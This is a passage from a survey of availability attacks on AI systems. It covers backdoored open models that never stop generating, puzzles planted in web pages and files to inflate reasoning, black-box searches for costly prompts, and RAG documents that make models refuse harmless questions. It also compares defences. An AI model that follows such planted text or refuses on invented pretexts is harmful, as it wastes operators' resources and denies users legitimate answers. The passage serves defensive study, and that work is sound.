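Someone who publishes an open model can choose the training method as well as the data. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on data in which 1% of the examples contained a trigger phrase. For those examples, they added a term to the ordinary loss *L*:

$$L_{\text{DoS}} = L + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_i(\text{end})$$

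*K* is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_i(\text{end})$ is the probability the model assigns to the end-of-sequence token at position *i*. Minimising the sum pushes this probability towards zero at every position, so the model almost never ends its answer. The penalty covers every position because the point where an answer would end couldn't be predicted.

With the trigger, average answers ranged from about 13,700 tokens to the full 16,384. Clean models given the same questions and trigger averaged 93 to 153 tokens. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' answers were of roughly normal length and quality. For one model, reducing the poisoned share to 0.1% made no difference. Without the extra term, when training only removed the end-of-sequence token from ordinary example answers, three of the four models still stopped at about the usual point.

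They also planted triggers in agents, which are models that use software tools. A poisoned coding agent always responded to the trigger by writing a program with an endless loop. An agent that operated a computer started a command that did nothing for more than a day, and a shopping agent kept trying to buy a product whose purchase button was broken. These attacks succeeded in 90–100% of tests, although the attacker had to poison 20% of the training data for the last two. An output cap can't stop an endless program, because the model has already finished writing it, so the operator needs a time limit on the program.

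### Triggers that lengthen reasoning

Users often don't read a model's reasoning, so an attacker can make it longer without changing the final answer. *BadReasoner* (2025) describes a backdoor with adjustable strength. At the lower setting, the trigger made the reasoning 2 to 4 times as long as in a clean model, and at the higher setting 3 to 5 times. Without the trigger, the length hardly changed.

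Later that year, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BadThink*, achieved much larger increases. They fine-tuned six models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on data that included examples with long but fluent padding before the correct working. The trigger, an unusually worded instruction to reason carefully, made the working 7 to 18 times as long on MATH-500, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 30 to 64 times as long on the easier school problems in GSM8K. The researchers poisoned 10% to 40% of the fine-tuning data, so an attacker would need to control a lot of it. For one 7-billion-parameter model, 10% was enough for the full effect.

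Liu and colleagues wanted the answers to stay correct so that nobody would notice the attack. This worked well for the larger models. With the longest padding, the 14-billion-parameter model lost no accuracy on either test. But the trigger cut accuracy on GSM8K by 82% for the smallest model and by 86% for one 7-billion-parameter model, drops that users would notice quickly.

### Testing a model before release

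Input filters that look for strange requests don't help much against these attacks, because sponge poisoning increases the computation needed for every input and a trigger can be an ordinary phrase. Limits on how many requests each user can send don't help much either if the extra load comes from normal use, so the buyer has to test the model itself.

To check for sponge poisoning, the buyer can simply run a set of ordinary images through the model on the intended hardware and record the time and energy. It is harder to know what result to expect. In tests by Cinà and colleagues, clean models had energy ratios of 0.63 to 0.77 and poisoned ones 0.81 to 0.98, so a cut-off of 0.79 would have caught every attack. But an attacker who knows the cut-off can reduce λ to stay below it. Cinà and colleagues also point out that the buyer can't easily estimate the right figure for a new model without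 training it.

A defender can solve this problem by comparing the model with a clean one, if a clean one exists. A customer who outsourced training to save money would have to pay for a second training run, but someone who downloaded an altered copy of a popular model only has to run the original beside it. The comparison can include the share of active neurons in each layer. Te Lintelo and colleagues found that sponge poisoning raised this share by 10–50% in every layer of one model, while their own edits sometimes raised it by only a few percentage points and left some layers unchanged.

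None of these tests will find a trigger that isn't in the test inputs. For language models, the tester can include requests known to cause runaway answers. If all 100 of Gao and colleagues' repetition requests ran to the cap, they would generate about 1.6 million tokens, which takes very little computation compared with training a model. But the tester would still miss triggers nobody had thought of. After release, the operator can look for answers that are unusually long or that reach the cap, though by then the attack has begun. Inspecting the style of the text isn't reliable. In a test by Liu and colleagues, a classifier distinguished padded working from normal working 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

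### Output caps and repairs

An output cap stops an answer from running forever, but the answer can still be long enough to be expensive. Suppose ordinary answers average 320 tokens and 1% of requests contain a trigger. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, each triggered answer can be 51 times as long as usual, which raises the total number of tokens by about 50%. With a cap of 2,000, the total rises by about 5%. But the lower cap would cut off more legitimate answers, and it could stop a reasoning model before it reached its answer. Providers have tended to raise their caps for this reason. Gao and colleagues list limits of 4,096 tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8,192 for GPT-4 and 16,384 for GPT-4o. Caps don't protect an image classifier from sponge poisoning, because its output is equally short whether or not it has been poisoned.

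Retraining can repair a sponge-poisoned classifier. Cinà and colleagues reversed the sign of λ, so that training rewarded inactive neurons. For VGG16 on faces, this lowered the energy ratio from 0.984 to 0.555, below that of the original clean model, and accuracy fell by only one percentage point. With traffic signs, the ratio fell only from 0.956 to 0.912. A full repair took as long as training a new model, and stopping early left a model that was less accurate or used more energy than a clean one. The researchers concluded that a victim would do better to discard the model.

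Repairs that use less computation are more effective against some attacks than others. Te Lintelo and colleagues set suspicious biases to zero and then retrained for 5% of the original training time. Against their own edits to ResNet-18, this reduced the extra energy from 3.0% to 0.8% on photographs of objects and raised accuracy from 87% to 91%. Against sponge poisoning of VGG16 on traffic signs, it left the extra energy at 25.8% and lowered accuracy from 74% to 51%. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) found that pruning, which removes parts of a network, reduced energy use and delay in both clean and poisoned models while keeping accuracy comparable.

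For language models, further fine-tuning on clean data may help. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) describes backdoors that made models recite planted texts of up to 10,000 characters, and reports that clean fine-tuning could weaken these backdoors. The result may not carry over to models that fail to stop, since reciting a fixed text is a different behavior.

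A company that still has the original model can repeat the fine-tuning from there, but it has to find the bad examples first or it will recreate the problem. A single answer of 16,384 tokens is easy to spot in a set of short ones, but the triggered attacks on open models also worked with short examples.

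## Reasoning models made to think for too long, 2025 and 2026

An attacker who can't interfere with a model's training can still try to make its answers run on, by choosing what it reads. The attacker looks for a piece of text *a* to add to an ordinary prompt *x*, so that the model assigns a low probability to the end-of-sequence token at every step:

$$\min_{a}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p(\text{end} \mid a, x, y_{<i})$$

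Here $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens generated before step *i*, and *K* is the number of steps the attacker considers. Gao and colleagues used a similar expression to poison models by changing their parameters, whereas this attacker changes only the prompt.

Small changes in the probability matter a lot. If it has the same value *q* at every step and the output cap is *B* tokens, the average length of an answer is

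$$\frac{1-(1-q)^B}{q}$$

With a cap of 16,384 tokens, a model with a 1% chance of ending its answer at each token writes 100 tokens on average, and lowering that chance to 0.01% raises the average to about 8,000.

According to *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), researchers slowed image-captioning software in 2022 by manipulating the scores it gives to possible next tokens. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024) described prompts that suppress the end-of-sequence token in large language models. Creating these prompts requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which commercial providers rarely reveal. The prompts also tend to be strings of unrelated words, and *ReasoningBomb* (2026) reports that a filter for improbable text catches them easily.

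Reasoning models gave attackers an easier method, because these models usually generate more reasoning tokens for harder problems. An attacker can use ordinary language to give the model more to reason about, without having to suppress the end-of-sequence token. The extra reasoning is often hidden from users, and output caps have to be high enough for hard questions.

### A puzzle planted in a web page

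Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) showed in *OVERTHINK* that the extra problem can come from a third party. They released the paper in February 2025 and later added tests of models from 2026. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Mars, and the chatbot looks up a web page that an attacker has edited to include a puzzle. The model solves the puzzle, then answers the user correctly without mentioning it. The user may notice only a longer wait. If the user pays a flat subscription, the company that runs the chatbot pays for the extra tokens.

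This is indirect prompt injection. Most such attacks try to change the answer, but here a wrong or strange answer would reveal the attack.

Reasoning models can spend more tokens on problems that people find easier. Across three models, a Sudoku took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models spend longest on tasks with many small steps they can check, because they keep going back to correct themselves. To prolong the reasoning, the researchers mostly used Markov decision processes, textbook exercises about moving between states and collecting rewards. They had another language model write variations on the exercise and kept the ones that produced the most reasoning.

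The planted text also has to give the model a plausible reason to solve the puzzle. With one early wording, a model ignored the task because it looked inappropriate.

The researchers tested nine models with a general version, which an attacker could insert in any page. FreshQA has factual questions with long Wikipedia articles, SQuAD has questions about short Wikipedia passages, and MuSR has long invented stories, such as murder mysteries, that require several steps of reasoning. The last column gives the largest increase among MuSR's three tasks.

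| Model | Reasoning tokens under attack, FreshQA | Increase, FreshQA | Increase, SQuAD | Largest increase, MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 7,150 | 13× | 46× | 10× |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 2,180 | 4× | 35× | 8× |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 3,680 | 9× | 36× | 12× |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 3,610 | 6× | 20× | 7× |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,190 | 6× | 20× | 2× |
| Gemini 2.5 | 5,820 | 13× | 39× | 6× |
| Claude 3.7 | 1,710 | 5× | 20× | 3× |
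| Grok | 10,590 | 11× | 27× | 11× |
| Mistral | 3,600 | 3× | 13× | 5× |

The 46-fold increase is so large mainly because SQuAD questions are easy, and o1 normally needed only 160 reasoning tokens to answer them. Under attack, the same puzzle made o1 use between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens on every set of questions.

The bill does not grow by the same factor either, because the customer also pays for the prompt. Kumar and colleagues quote GPT-5.5 Pro prices of $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens, so an output token costs 4.5 times as much as an input token. At that ratio, the attack on o1 would multiply the cost of a SQuAD question by about 34. It would multiply the cost of a FreshQA question by only about 4, because the prompt includes an article of more than 7,000 tokens.

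Accuracy mostly changed by a few percentage points in either direction. Some drops were larger, such as from 80% to 66% for Claude 3.7 on murder mysteries, but the samples were small. Almost none of the answers mentioned the puzzle.

An attacker can lengthen a model's reasoning further by tailoring the puzzle to a page's subject. On FreshQA questions, GPT-5's reasoning grew about 6-fold with the general version, 24-fold with a tailored one and 28-fold when the researchers also searched for the most demanding variation. Some puzzles also worked on other models. One developed on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than a puzzle developed on DeepSeek-R1 itself did.

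Pictures had a weaker effect. The researchers added irrelevant details, such as unusual art styles or captions in other languages, to photographs of everyday things and asked simple questions about them. Reasoning grew 2.7-fold for Kimi K2.6, 2.2-fold for GPT-5 and 1.5-fold for Claude Sonnet 5.

They also planted puzzles in files that coding agents read. Their summary gives a maximum 17-fold increase, but the largest average in the detailed results is 12.7-fold, for the open-source agent OpenCode. The largest increases were 4.3-fold for OpenAI's Codex and 2.8-fold for Claude Code. The finished programs passed all their tests. Codex's total output also nearly quadrupled, partly because agents wrote extra programs to solve the puzzle.

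Newer models can use more reasoning tokens under attack than older ones. On FreshQA, the number rose from 2,180 for o3-mini (January 2025) to 3,610 for GPT-5 (August 2025), and from 1,710 for Claude 3.7 (February 2025) to about 3,900 for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). But o1, which is older than all of these, used 7,150. The results show that newer models are still vulnerable, but not that each generation is worse than the last.

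### Searching for costly prompts without access to the model

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker sends the prompts directly. The attacker can't see the model's parameters or probabilities, and learns only how long each answer is. The search on Azure's translator was similar, but used response time instead of answer length.

The number of possible prompts is enormous, and changing one word can change the answer completely, so trying words at random wastes a lot of queries. Language models represent each token as a long list of numbers called an embedding. With 4,096 numbers per token, a 20-token prompt corresponds to about 80,000 numbers, which is still too many to search. ThinkTrap therefore works with a list *z* of only 20 numbers and expands it with a fixed random matrix *A*:

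$$E = Az$$

The software replaces each embedding in *E* with the nearest token in a public model's vocabulary and sends the resulting text to the target. It tries a batch of lists, keeps those that produced the longest answers, and samples the next batch near them.

Li and colleagues tested eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, a small OpenAI reasoning model, Mistral's Magistral, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2. They counted a search as successful if it produced an answer of more than 4,000 tokens. The search needed a total of about 10,000 tokens for four of the models and up to 100,000 for the others. At 2025 prices, it cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek-R1, 10 cents for Gemini and 44 cents for the OpenAI model.

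The prompts were usually specific to one model. When prompts developed for a small Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned were given to other Llama models, those models produced fewer than 800 tokens. The prompts worked better on models fine-tuned on the same DeepSeek data, so the weakness may come from fine-tuning.

The researchers tested overloading only on their own servers, not on any commercial service. They sent ten requests a minute, few enough to stay within a typical rate limit. Each request kept the server busy for about four minutes, so around 40 were soon running at once. After about 80 requests the server ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out. In the worst cases, throughput for all users fell to 1% of normal and response times rose 100-fold.

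This server was small, with four consumer graphics cards running an 8-billion-parameter model. When the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens, it still slowed down considerably, and only a cap of 128 kept it stable. Ten answers of 256 tokens a minute come to only 43 tokens a second, so a server that slows down at that rate has very little capacity. The same attack on a large commercial service would need far more requests.

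### How researchers measure runaway answers

Comparing these attacks is difficult because researchers use different models, caps and measures. Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, proposed a common benchmark. Its main measure is the over-generation factor,

$$\text{OGF} = \frac{L}{C}$$

where *L* is the length of the answer in tokens and *C* is the model's context window, the amount of text it is designed to handle at once. The benchmark also records the stall rate, the share of answers that reach the output cap without an end-of-sequence token. For the main tests, the cap was about four times the context window.

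The researchers used an evolutionary search to find short strings of English words, and trained a small neural network to write longer prefixes. The search worked well on Phi-3-mini, with an average factor of 1.39, compared with 0.51 for random words, but on two other models it was hardly better than random words. The table shows results for the network, which was trained only on Llama-2-7B.

| Model | OGF without attack | OGF under attack | Stall rate under attack |
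|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.36 | 2.04 | 28.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.66 | 2.70 | 46.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.82 | 1.52 | 0.3% |

These are small, old models, and some were not trained as chatbots, so they may never have learned when to end an answer. The over-generation factor is also a poor measure for current models. An answer of 16,384 tokens scores 4 on a model with a 4,096-token window but less than 0.02 on one with a million-token window, even if both models take equally long to generate it. The stall rate doesn't have this problem, although it depends on the cap.

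*From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (2026) assigns personas to a model to lengthen its reasoning, and counts prompt, reasoning and answer tokens separately. The separate counts make it easier to estimate how much computation the attack uses, since the attacker's prompt can also be long.

*Chatter Attack*, from November 2026, takes a different approach from the older attacks on the end-of-sequence token. Miao and colleagues argue that trying to control thousands of future tokens is unreliable, because one unexpected token can send the answer in another direction. They instead look for a prefix that makes the model begin with a short expression of doubt. The attacker minimises

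$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{IA}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{GE}}$$

The first term is low when the model is likely to begin with the chosen phrase. The second is low when the model attends to that phrase again at later turning points, such as after the word "however". The third is low when the model is uncertain about its next token. The coefficients α, β and λ set the weight of each term. When all three terms are low, the model keeps reconsidering its answer.

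The table shows the average number of tokens on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. For the first three models the attacker knew the parameters.

| Model | How the attacker found the prefix | Normal | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Full access | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5× |
| QwQ-32B | Full access | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3× |
| gpt-oss-20b | Full access | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8× |
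| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Search through queries | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9× |
| OpenAI o3 | Copied from gpt-oss-20b | 363 | 798 | 2.2× |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Copied from the 7B model | 854 | 1,060 | 1.2× |

The largest increase was on a small model to which the attacker had full access, and prefixes copied to the commercial services had a much weaker effect. A search aimed at DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, increased that model's output by a factor of 2.6 to 3.2 on three harder sets of tasks.

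Unlike OverThink, the attack often ruins the answer. On the harder MATH-500, it reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 92.5% to 16.4%, mostly because the model reached the output cap before it finished.

How attacks rank depends heavily on who compares them. Miao and colleagues found that four versions of OverThink at most doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's output on GSM8K. Kumar and colleagues found that OverThink increased o1's reasoning almost 15-fold, while two rival attacks achieved 1.2-fold or less. Each group tested its own attack in the conditions it was designed for, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general.

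### Why a few long requests delay everyone

An attack on length harms other users when they have to share a processor. The simplest case is a processor that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. Yang, Jiao and Xu (2024), in *A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length*, apply a standard formula to this case. If requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each needs a processing time *S*, the mean wait before processing starts is

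$$W = \frac{\lambda\,E[S^2]}{2(1-\rho)}, \qquad \rho = \lambda\,E[S]$$

*E* means the average, and ρ is the load, the share of time the processor is busy. The formula holds only if the load is below 1. Processing time appears squared because a long request makes each person behind it wait longer, and more people arrive while it is running.

Suppose one request arrives every two seconds on average and each takes one second. The load is 0.5, and the mean wait is

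$$W = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{2 \times 0.5} = 0.5 \text{ seconds}$$

Now suppose that 1% of requests take 40 seconds. The average processing time rises only to 1.39 seconds, but the average of its square rises from 1 to 16.99. The load is 0.695, and

$$W = \frac{0.5 \times 16.99}{2 \times 0.305} \approx 14 \text{ seconds}$$

If the same load came from extra one-second requests, the wait would be about 1.1 seconds, so most of the delay comes from differences in request length. When 2% of requests are long, the wait is 75 seconds, and above about 2.6% the queue grows without limit.

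Real services process many requests together, which changes the result. In a fixed batch, everyone waits for the longest answer, but with continuous batching a long answer takes up only one of many places. *Queue management for slo-oriented large language model serving* (2024) estimates the wait for a new request as

$$W = \frac{O}{\Theta}$$

where *O* is the total number of output tokens still to come from the requests ahead in the queue, and Θ is the number of tokens the processor generates per second for all requests combined. A request that is 40 times as long then adds 40 times as much to the wait, without the extra penalty from squaring.

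Continuous batching works well until memory runs out. The example 70-billion-parameter model described earlier needs 320 KiB of cache per token, so an answer of 16,384 tokens takes up 5 GiB by the time it ends. A few dozen such answers could fill the spare memory of several large processors, and new requests would then have to wait for an answer to finish.

Miao and colleagues tested a server that had not reached that point. They ran the 7-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia A800 processor with modern serving software and sent it 20 requests a minute, 10% of them attacks. The average number of requests in progress rose from 2.2 to 17.4, but the cache was only 17% full. The first token took 40 milliseconds instead of 22, and generation slowed from 79 tokens a second to 60. That is still about ten times reading speed, so few users would have noticed the change. At this level, the attack increased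 the operator's costs but was hardly a denial of service.

### Caps and reasoning budgets

An output cap that stopped any request still running after 10 seconds would cut the mean wait in the one-at-a-time queue above from 14 seconds to about 1.1. Yang and colleagues also found that a limit affecting a very small share of requests can greatly reduce the delay for everyone.

However, a token cap also cuts off legitimate long answers, and users may still have to pay for the truncated output. DeepSeek-V4-Pro normally used an average of 5,980 tokens on computer tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, so a cap of 8,192, which Miao and colleagues tried, would probably cut off many of them. The same cap wouldn't affect most of the attacked answers to school mathematics problems, which averaged 2,860 tokens even though they were 12 times longer than normal.

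A reasoning budget limits only the working, and the operator can set a different one for each kind of question. Ozbas and Bastopcu (2026), in *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers*, model the chance of a correct answer after ℓ reasoning tokens as

$$p(\ell) = A\left(1-e^{-b\ell}\right) + D$$

*D* is the accuracy without reasoning, *A* is the most that reasoning can add, and *b* is larger for questions that need less reasoning. Suppose *b* is 1/500 for easy questions and 1/5,000 for hard ones. A budget of 2,000 tokens then gives easy questions 98% of the possible benefit, but hard ones only 33%. Ozbas and Bastopcu therefore calculate a separate budget for each type of question, balancing accuracy against the wait that longer reasoning causes for others.

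For this to work, the system has to judge correctly how hard a question is, and planted text could mislead it. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the budget from the user's own question, before the model reads any outside text. This would stop a puzzle in a web page from raising the budget, but it would also set too small a budget for a simple question about a difficult document.

OpenAI's effort settings limit reasoning less strictly than a token budget does. Under attack, o1 used 10,180 reasoning tokens at high effort and 4,940 at low effort. The lower setting cut token use by about half, but the model still used six times as many tokens as it normally did at high effort.

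### Charging by the token and taking turns

Charging by the token makes direct attacks expensive to sustain. DeepSeek-R1 cost $2.15 per million output tokens in mid-2025, so sending ten requests a minute that each produce 16,384 tokens would cost about $500 a day. The provider would receive that money but might not have enough processors for its other customers. Attackers with free accounts avoid this cost, and in an OverThink attack the victim pays for the tokens.

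Honest users with hard questions also pay more under this system, and they can't easily predict how much because they often can't see the reasoning they are paying for. A spending limit prevents a surprise bill but may stop the work before it is finished.

Fair scheduling makes long requests take turns with others. Li and colleagues tested one such method, Virtual Token Counter, on a larger server with eight Ascend processors. Each request could generate up to a fixed number of tokens, for example 1,024, before it went to the back of the queue. This kept the server running under an attack from one user. Software that looked for repeated phrases did much worse. The runaway answers repeated ideas more than exact words, so the server collapsed after several dozen attack prompts.

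The queue example shows who pays for this. In an ideal version, where the processor switches between requests in very short turns, a request that needs *x* seconds of work takes *x*/(1 − ρ) seconds on average. With the load of 0.695 from before, the two policies compare as follows:

| Work needed | Total time, in order of arrival | Total time, taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
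| 40 seconds | 54 seconds | 131 seconds |

Nearly everyone gets an answer sooner, but an honest user with a 40-second question waits more than twice as long. The system also has to store the cache of each paused request. If several attackers send long requests at once, the queue can still fill up, and Li and colleagues expect honest users to face long delays.

Limiting the number of requests per user gave little protection in Miao and colleagues' server test, because the attack needs few requests. The table shows several of the measures they tried.

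| Defence | Requests in progress | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 22 ms |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 40 ms |
| Cap of 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 30 ms |
| Limits on each user's requests and tokens | 16.4 | 43 ms |
| A second model that looks for excessive reasoning | 6.2 | 31 ms |
| Stopping suspicious answers early | 26.0 | 68 ms |

Stopping answers early made the server slower than having no defence, which is odd because it should free up the processor. The results may vary a lot between runs. The second model reduced the load but missed up to 66% of the attacks, because an attacked model's reasoning looks much like normal reasoning about a hard problem.

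### Filtering what the model reads

The operator can try to remove a planted puzzle by cleaning the retrieved text before the model reads it. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial or open-source prompt-injection detectors, and none flagged the attack. The puzzle contains nothing harmful, so there is little for a detector to find.

They then had GPT-4o remove everything irrelevant to the user's question, and tested this filter on MuSR stories. Without an attack or a filter, accuracy was 60%. For puzzles tailored to the story, filtering cut reasoning to below its normal length, but accuracy fell to 30% because the filter also removed clues that the model needed. For the general puzzle, the model still used about six times as many reasoning tokens even after filtering, and accuracy fell to zero.

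Paraphrasing the text was more successful. It cut reasoning to below the normal amount for the general puzzle, with 50% accuracy, and to 1.5 times normal for the tailored puzzle, with 40% accuracy. Kumar and colleagues describe existing defences as largely ineffective, which seems too harsh a judgement of paraphrasing. But rewriting every document takes computation, and it reduces accuracy mainly on questions that depend on exact details in a long text.

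*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) filters the user's prompt instead. It first compares the prompt with a database of known attacks, then looks for exact pieces of those attacks, and finally uses a separate language model to check whether the prompt seems designed to waste computation. If an attack gets through and causes a runaway answer, the system isolates the part of the prompt that caused it, adds that part to the database and rewrites the separate model's instructions.

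The researchers used the F1 score, which is 100 if a filter catches every attack and raises no false alarms. SHIELD scored between 95 and 100 on four kinds of attack. A simple filter for improbable text did about as well on the three that contain strings of unrelated words, but scored only 37 on AutoDoS, which uses fluent language. None of the four hides a puzzle in a retrieved page, as OverThink does, so the tests don't show whether SHIELD would catch OverThink.

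The three checks take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. Sivaroopan and colleagues point out that the system saves time when it catches an attack at an early stage. But an honest prompt has to pass all three checks, so unless they run in parallel, every honest user waits almost 1.8 seconds before the model starts.

A false alarm is worse than the delay for a user with a hard question. A request for a long, careful analysis can closely resemble a fluent attack, and SHIELD rejects a prompt as soon as it fails one check. The researchers set the threshold for the first check high enough that it flagged no legitimate prompts in a validation set of 100. A lower threshold would catch more attacks early but also turn away more legitimate questions. They recommend human supervision before anyone lets the system lower the threshold automatically.

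## Systems made to refuse legitimate requests

Language models are designed to refuse some requests, for example when they lack the information to answer or when an answer might be dangerous. An attacker can exploit this by making a harmless request look like one of those cases. The service keeps running and responds promptly, but refuses the request. Users see refusals often enough that one more is unlikely to make them suspect an attack.

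### How a model answers from documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for material relevant to the user's question and gives the best matches to the model along with the question. A company can use RAG to make a chatbot answer from the company's manuals, and can change the answers by updating the manuals.

The search usually compares meanings, not exact words. An embedding model turns each document *d* into a list of numbers *E(d)*, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question *Q* arrives, the software typically scores each document by cosine similarity:

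$$\text{sim}(Q,d)=\frac{E(Q)\cdot E(d)}{\|E(Q)\|\,\|E(d)\|}$$

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The model receives the *k* documents with the highest scores, where *k* might be five. If the collection includes web pages, reviews or customer feedback, outsiders can write some of its documents.

### One document that blocks an answer

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed in *Machine Against the RAG* that a single planted document can stop a RAG system from answering a particular question, an attack they call jamming. A business owner might use it to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary. The attacker can add one document, edit it repeatedly and ask the system questions, but can't change other documents and doesn't know which models the system uses. The attacker also needs to know the exact wording of the victim's question, which is plausible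 where staff use an AI system to fill in standard questionnaires.

The attack works only if the system retrieves the planted document and the document outweighs the four genuine ones retrieved with it. The researchers began each planted document with the question it targeted, and the system retrieved it for that question more than 97% of the time. The system never retrieved it for any of the other test questions.

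They tried three ways of blocking the answer. The first was a plain instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse, which is ordinary indirect prompt injection. The second was a passage, written by a language model, implying that no answer was available. The third was a search, much like the searches for sponge examples, that changed one token at a time and kept the version whose response was closest in meaning to a chosen refusal. The grounds for refusal were that the documents lacked the information, or that an answer might be harmful or false. A search took 160 rounds on average, with 32 new variations in each, so blocking one question took roughly 5,000 test answers.

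Shafran and colleagues tested 100 questions from Natural Questions, with 2.6 million Wikipedia documents, and 100 from MS MARCO, with 8.8 million web documents. They counted only questions that the system had answered before the attack. The table shows the share of these questions that the search method blocked, across two embedding models and the three refusals.

| Model | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
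|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60–72% | 58–65% |
| Llama-2-13B | 52–60% | 51–57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59–73% | 44–54% |
| Vicuna-7B | 44–51% | 41–54% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34–50% | 31–44% |
| Mistral-7B | 32–45% | 28–44% |

Plain instructions often blocked more answers than passages written by a language model. With one embedding model and the refusal about missing information, the instructions blocked 73–87% of answers on Natural Questions, compared with 20–53% for the passages. But the instructions work only if the model follows instructions it finds in documents, and developers try to train models not to.

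Documents developed on one model rarely worked on another. Those developed on the six small models blocked at most 19% of answers on the other small models, and at most 13% on eight larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also ran the search directly against three commercial models, with ten questions each, and blocked three answers on GPT-4o mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o. They called the results inconclusive, so it isn't clear whether larger models are easier or harder to jam.

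Llama-2-7B had the best score for avoiding toxic text and was also the easiest to jam. Shafran and colleagues suggest that a model trained to avoid unsafe answers is easier to make refuse. This is plausible, but they compared toxicity scores for only three models.

### Defences against jamming

The documents produced by the search are easy to detect because they contain gibberish. Their average perplexity was 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents, and a filter could separate the two almost perfectly.

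Rewording the user's question also reduced the attack's success rate, to between 2% and 16%. But in 5–14% of cases the system failed to give an answer it would have given to the original wording, while in 6–10% it gave an answer it otherwise would not have. In one case the rewording software translated a question about the Hindu festival of Holi into Hindi, and Llama-2-7B took it to be about Passover.

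Retrieving more documents weakens the effect of the planted one. Retrieving ten documents instead of three reduced the attack's success rate from 72% to 26% for Vicuna-7B, but only from 60% to 51% for Llama-2-7B.

The researchers also tested two training methods that teach models to ignore instructions in documents. StruQ mostly stopped plain instructions on two of three models, but usually made the search-based attack more successful. SecAlign kept the success rate of both attacks to 20% or less. Its developers acknowledge that it may also make a model ignore legitimate instructions.

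### Invented risks

In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the jamming attack on newer models. The attack blocked 20–25% of GPT-5.2's answers, which fell to about 5–7% when a prompt-injection filter screened new documents. Their own attack, TabooRAG, was much more effective.

TabooRAG uses a language model to write a plausible document that places the subject of a question in an invented legal or safety context. For example, a fictitious court order can make a harmless question about someone's identity look like a request for protected information. The target model refuses because it applies its own safety rules to the false information, even though the document contains no instruction to refuse.

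The attacker can test drafts on a different model, so they don't need to query the target. Developers train models to refuse similar kinds of requests, so a document that works on one model often works on others. Documents developed on the small Llama-3-8B blocked 83% of GPT-5.2's answers on Natural Questions. Each document took about nine calls to a language model, compared with about 3,900 for the jamming search.

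The table shows the share of answers blocked, with and without the filter on new documents. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several documents.

| Questions | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, filtered | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 76.3% | 73.1% | 64.4% | 60.0% |
| MS MARCO | 68.5% | 67.8% | 59.6% | 58.9% |
| HotpotQA | 94.5% | 76.0% | 61.1% | 51.5% |

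The earlier defences gave little protection. Perplexity no longer separated planted documents from real ones, and retrieving more documents sometimes made the attack more successful. Rewording the question reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 to 44% on MS MARCO but hardly changed the other results. A classifier trained to spot fake news reduced the success rate from 76% to 54% on Natural Questions and had almost no effect on MS MARCO.

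A planted document can also make an answer useless without causing a refusal. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, call this a soft failure. When asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", for example, the model discusses the song and mentions conflicting accounts that the attacker invented, but never commits to an answer. On three small, older models, about 80–98% of questions led to soft failures, as judged by another language model that rated the answers' usefulness. Users would probably blame a gap in the documents.

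### Disabled tools, empty replies and altered letters

Vassilev and colleagues list several availability attacks under indirect prompt injection. These attacks reach a system the same way as jamming and the OverThink puzzles, but some of them disable only part of it. For example, if planted text bars a chatbot from using web search, the chatbot still replies, but without current information.

An attacker can force an empty reply by planting text that instructs the model to begin every sentence with the end-of-sequence token, which ends the reply before it starts.

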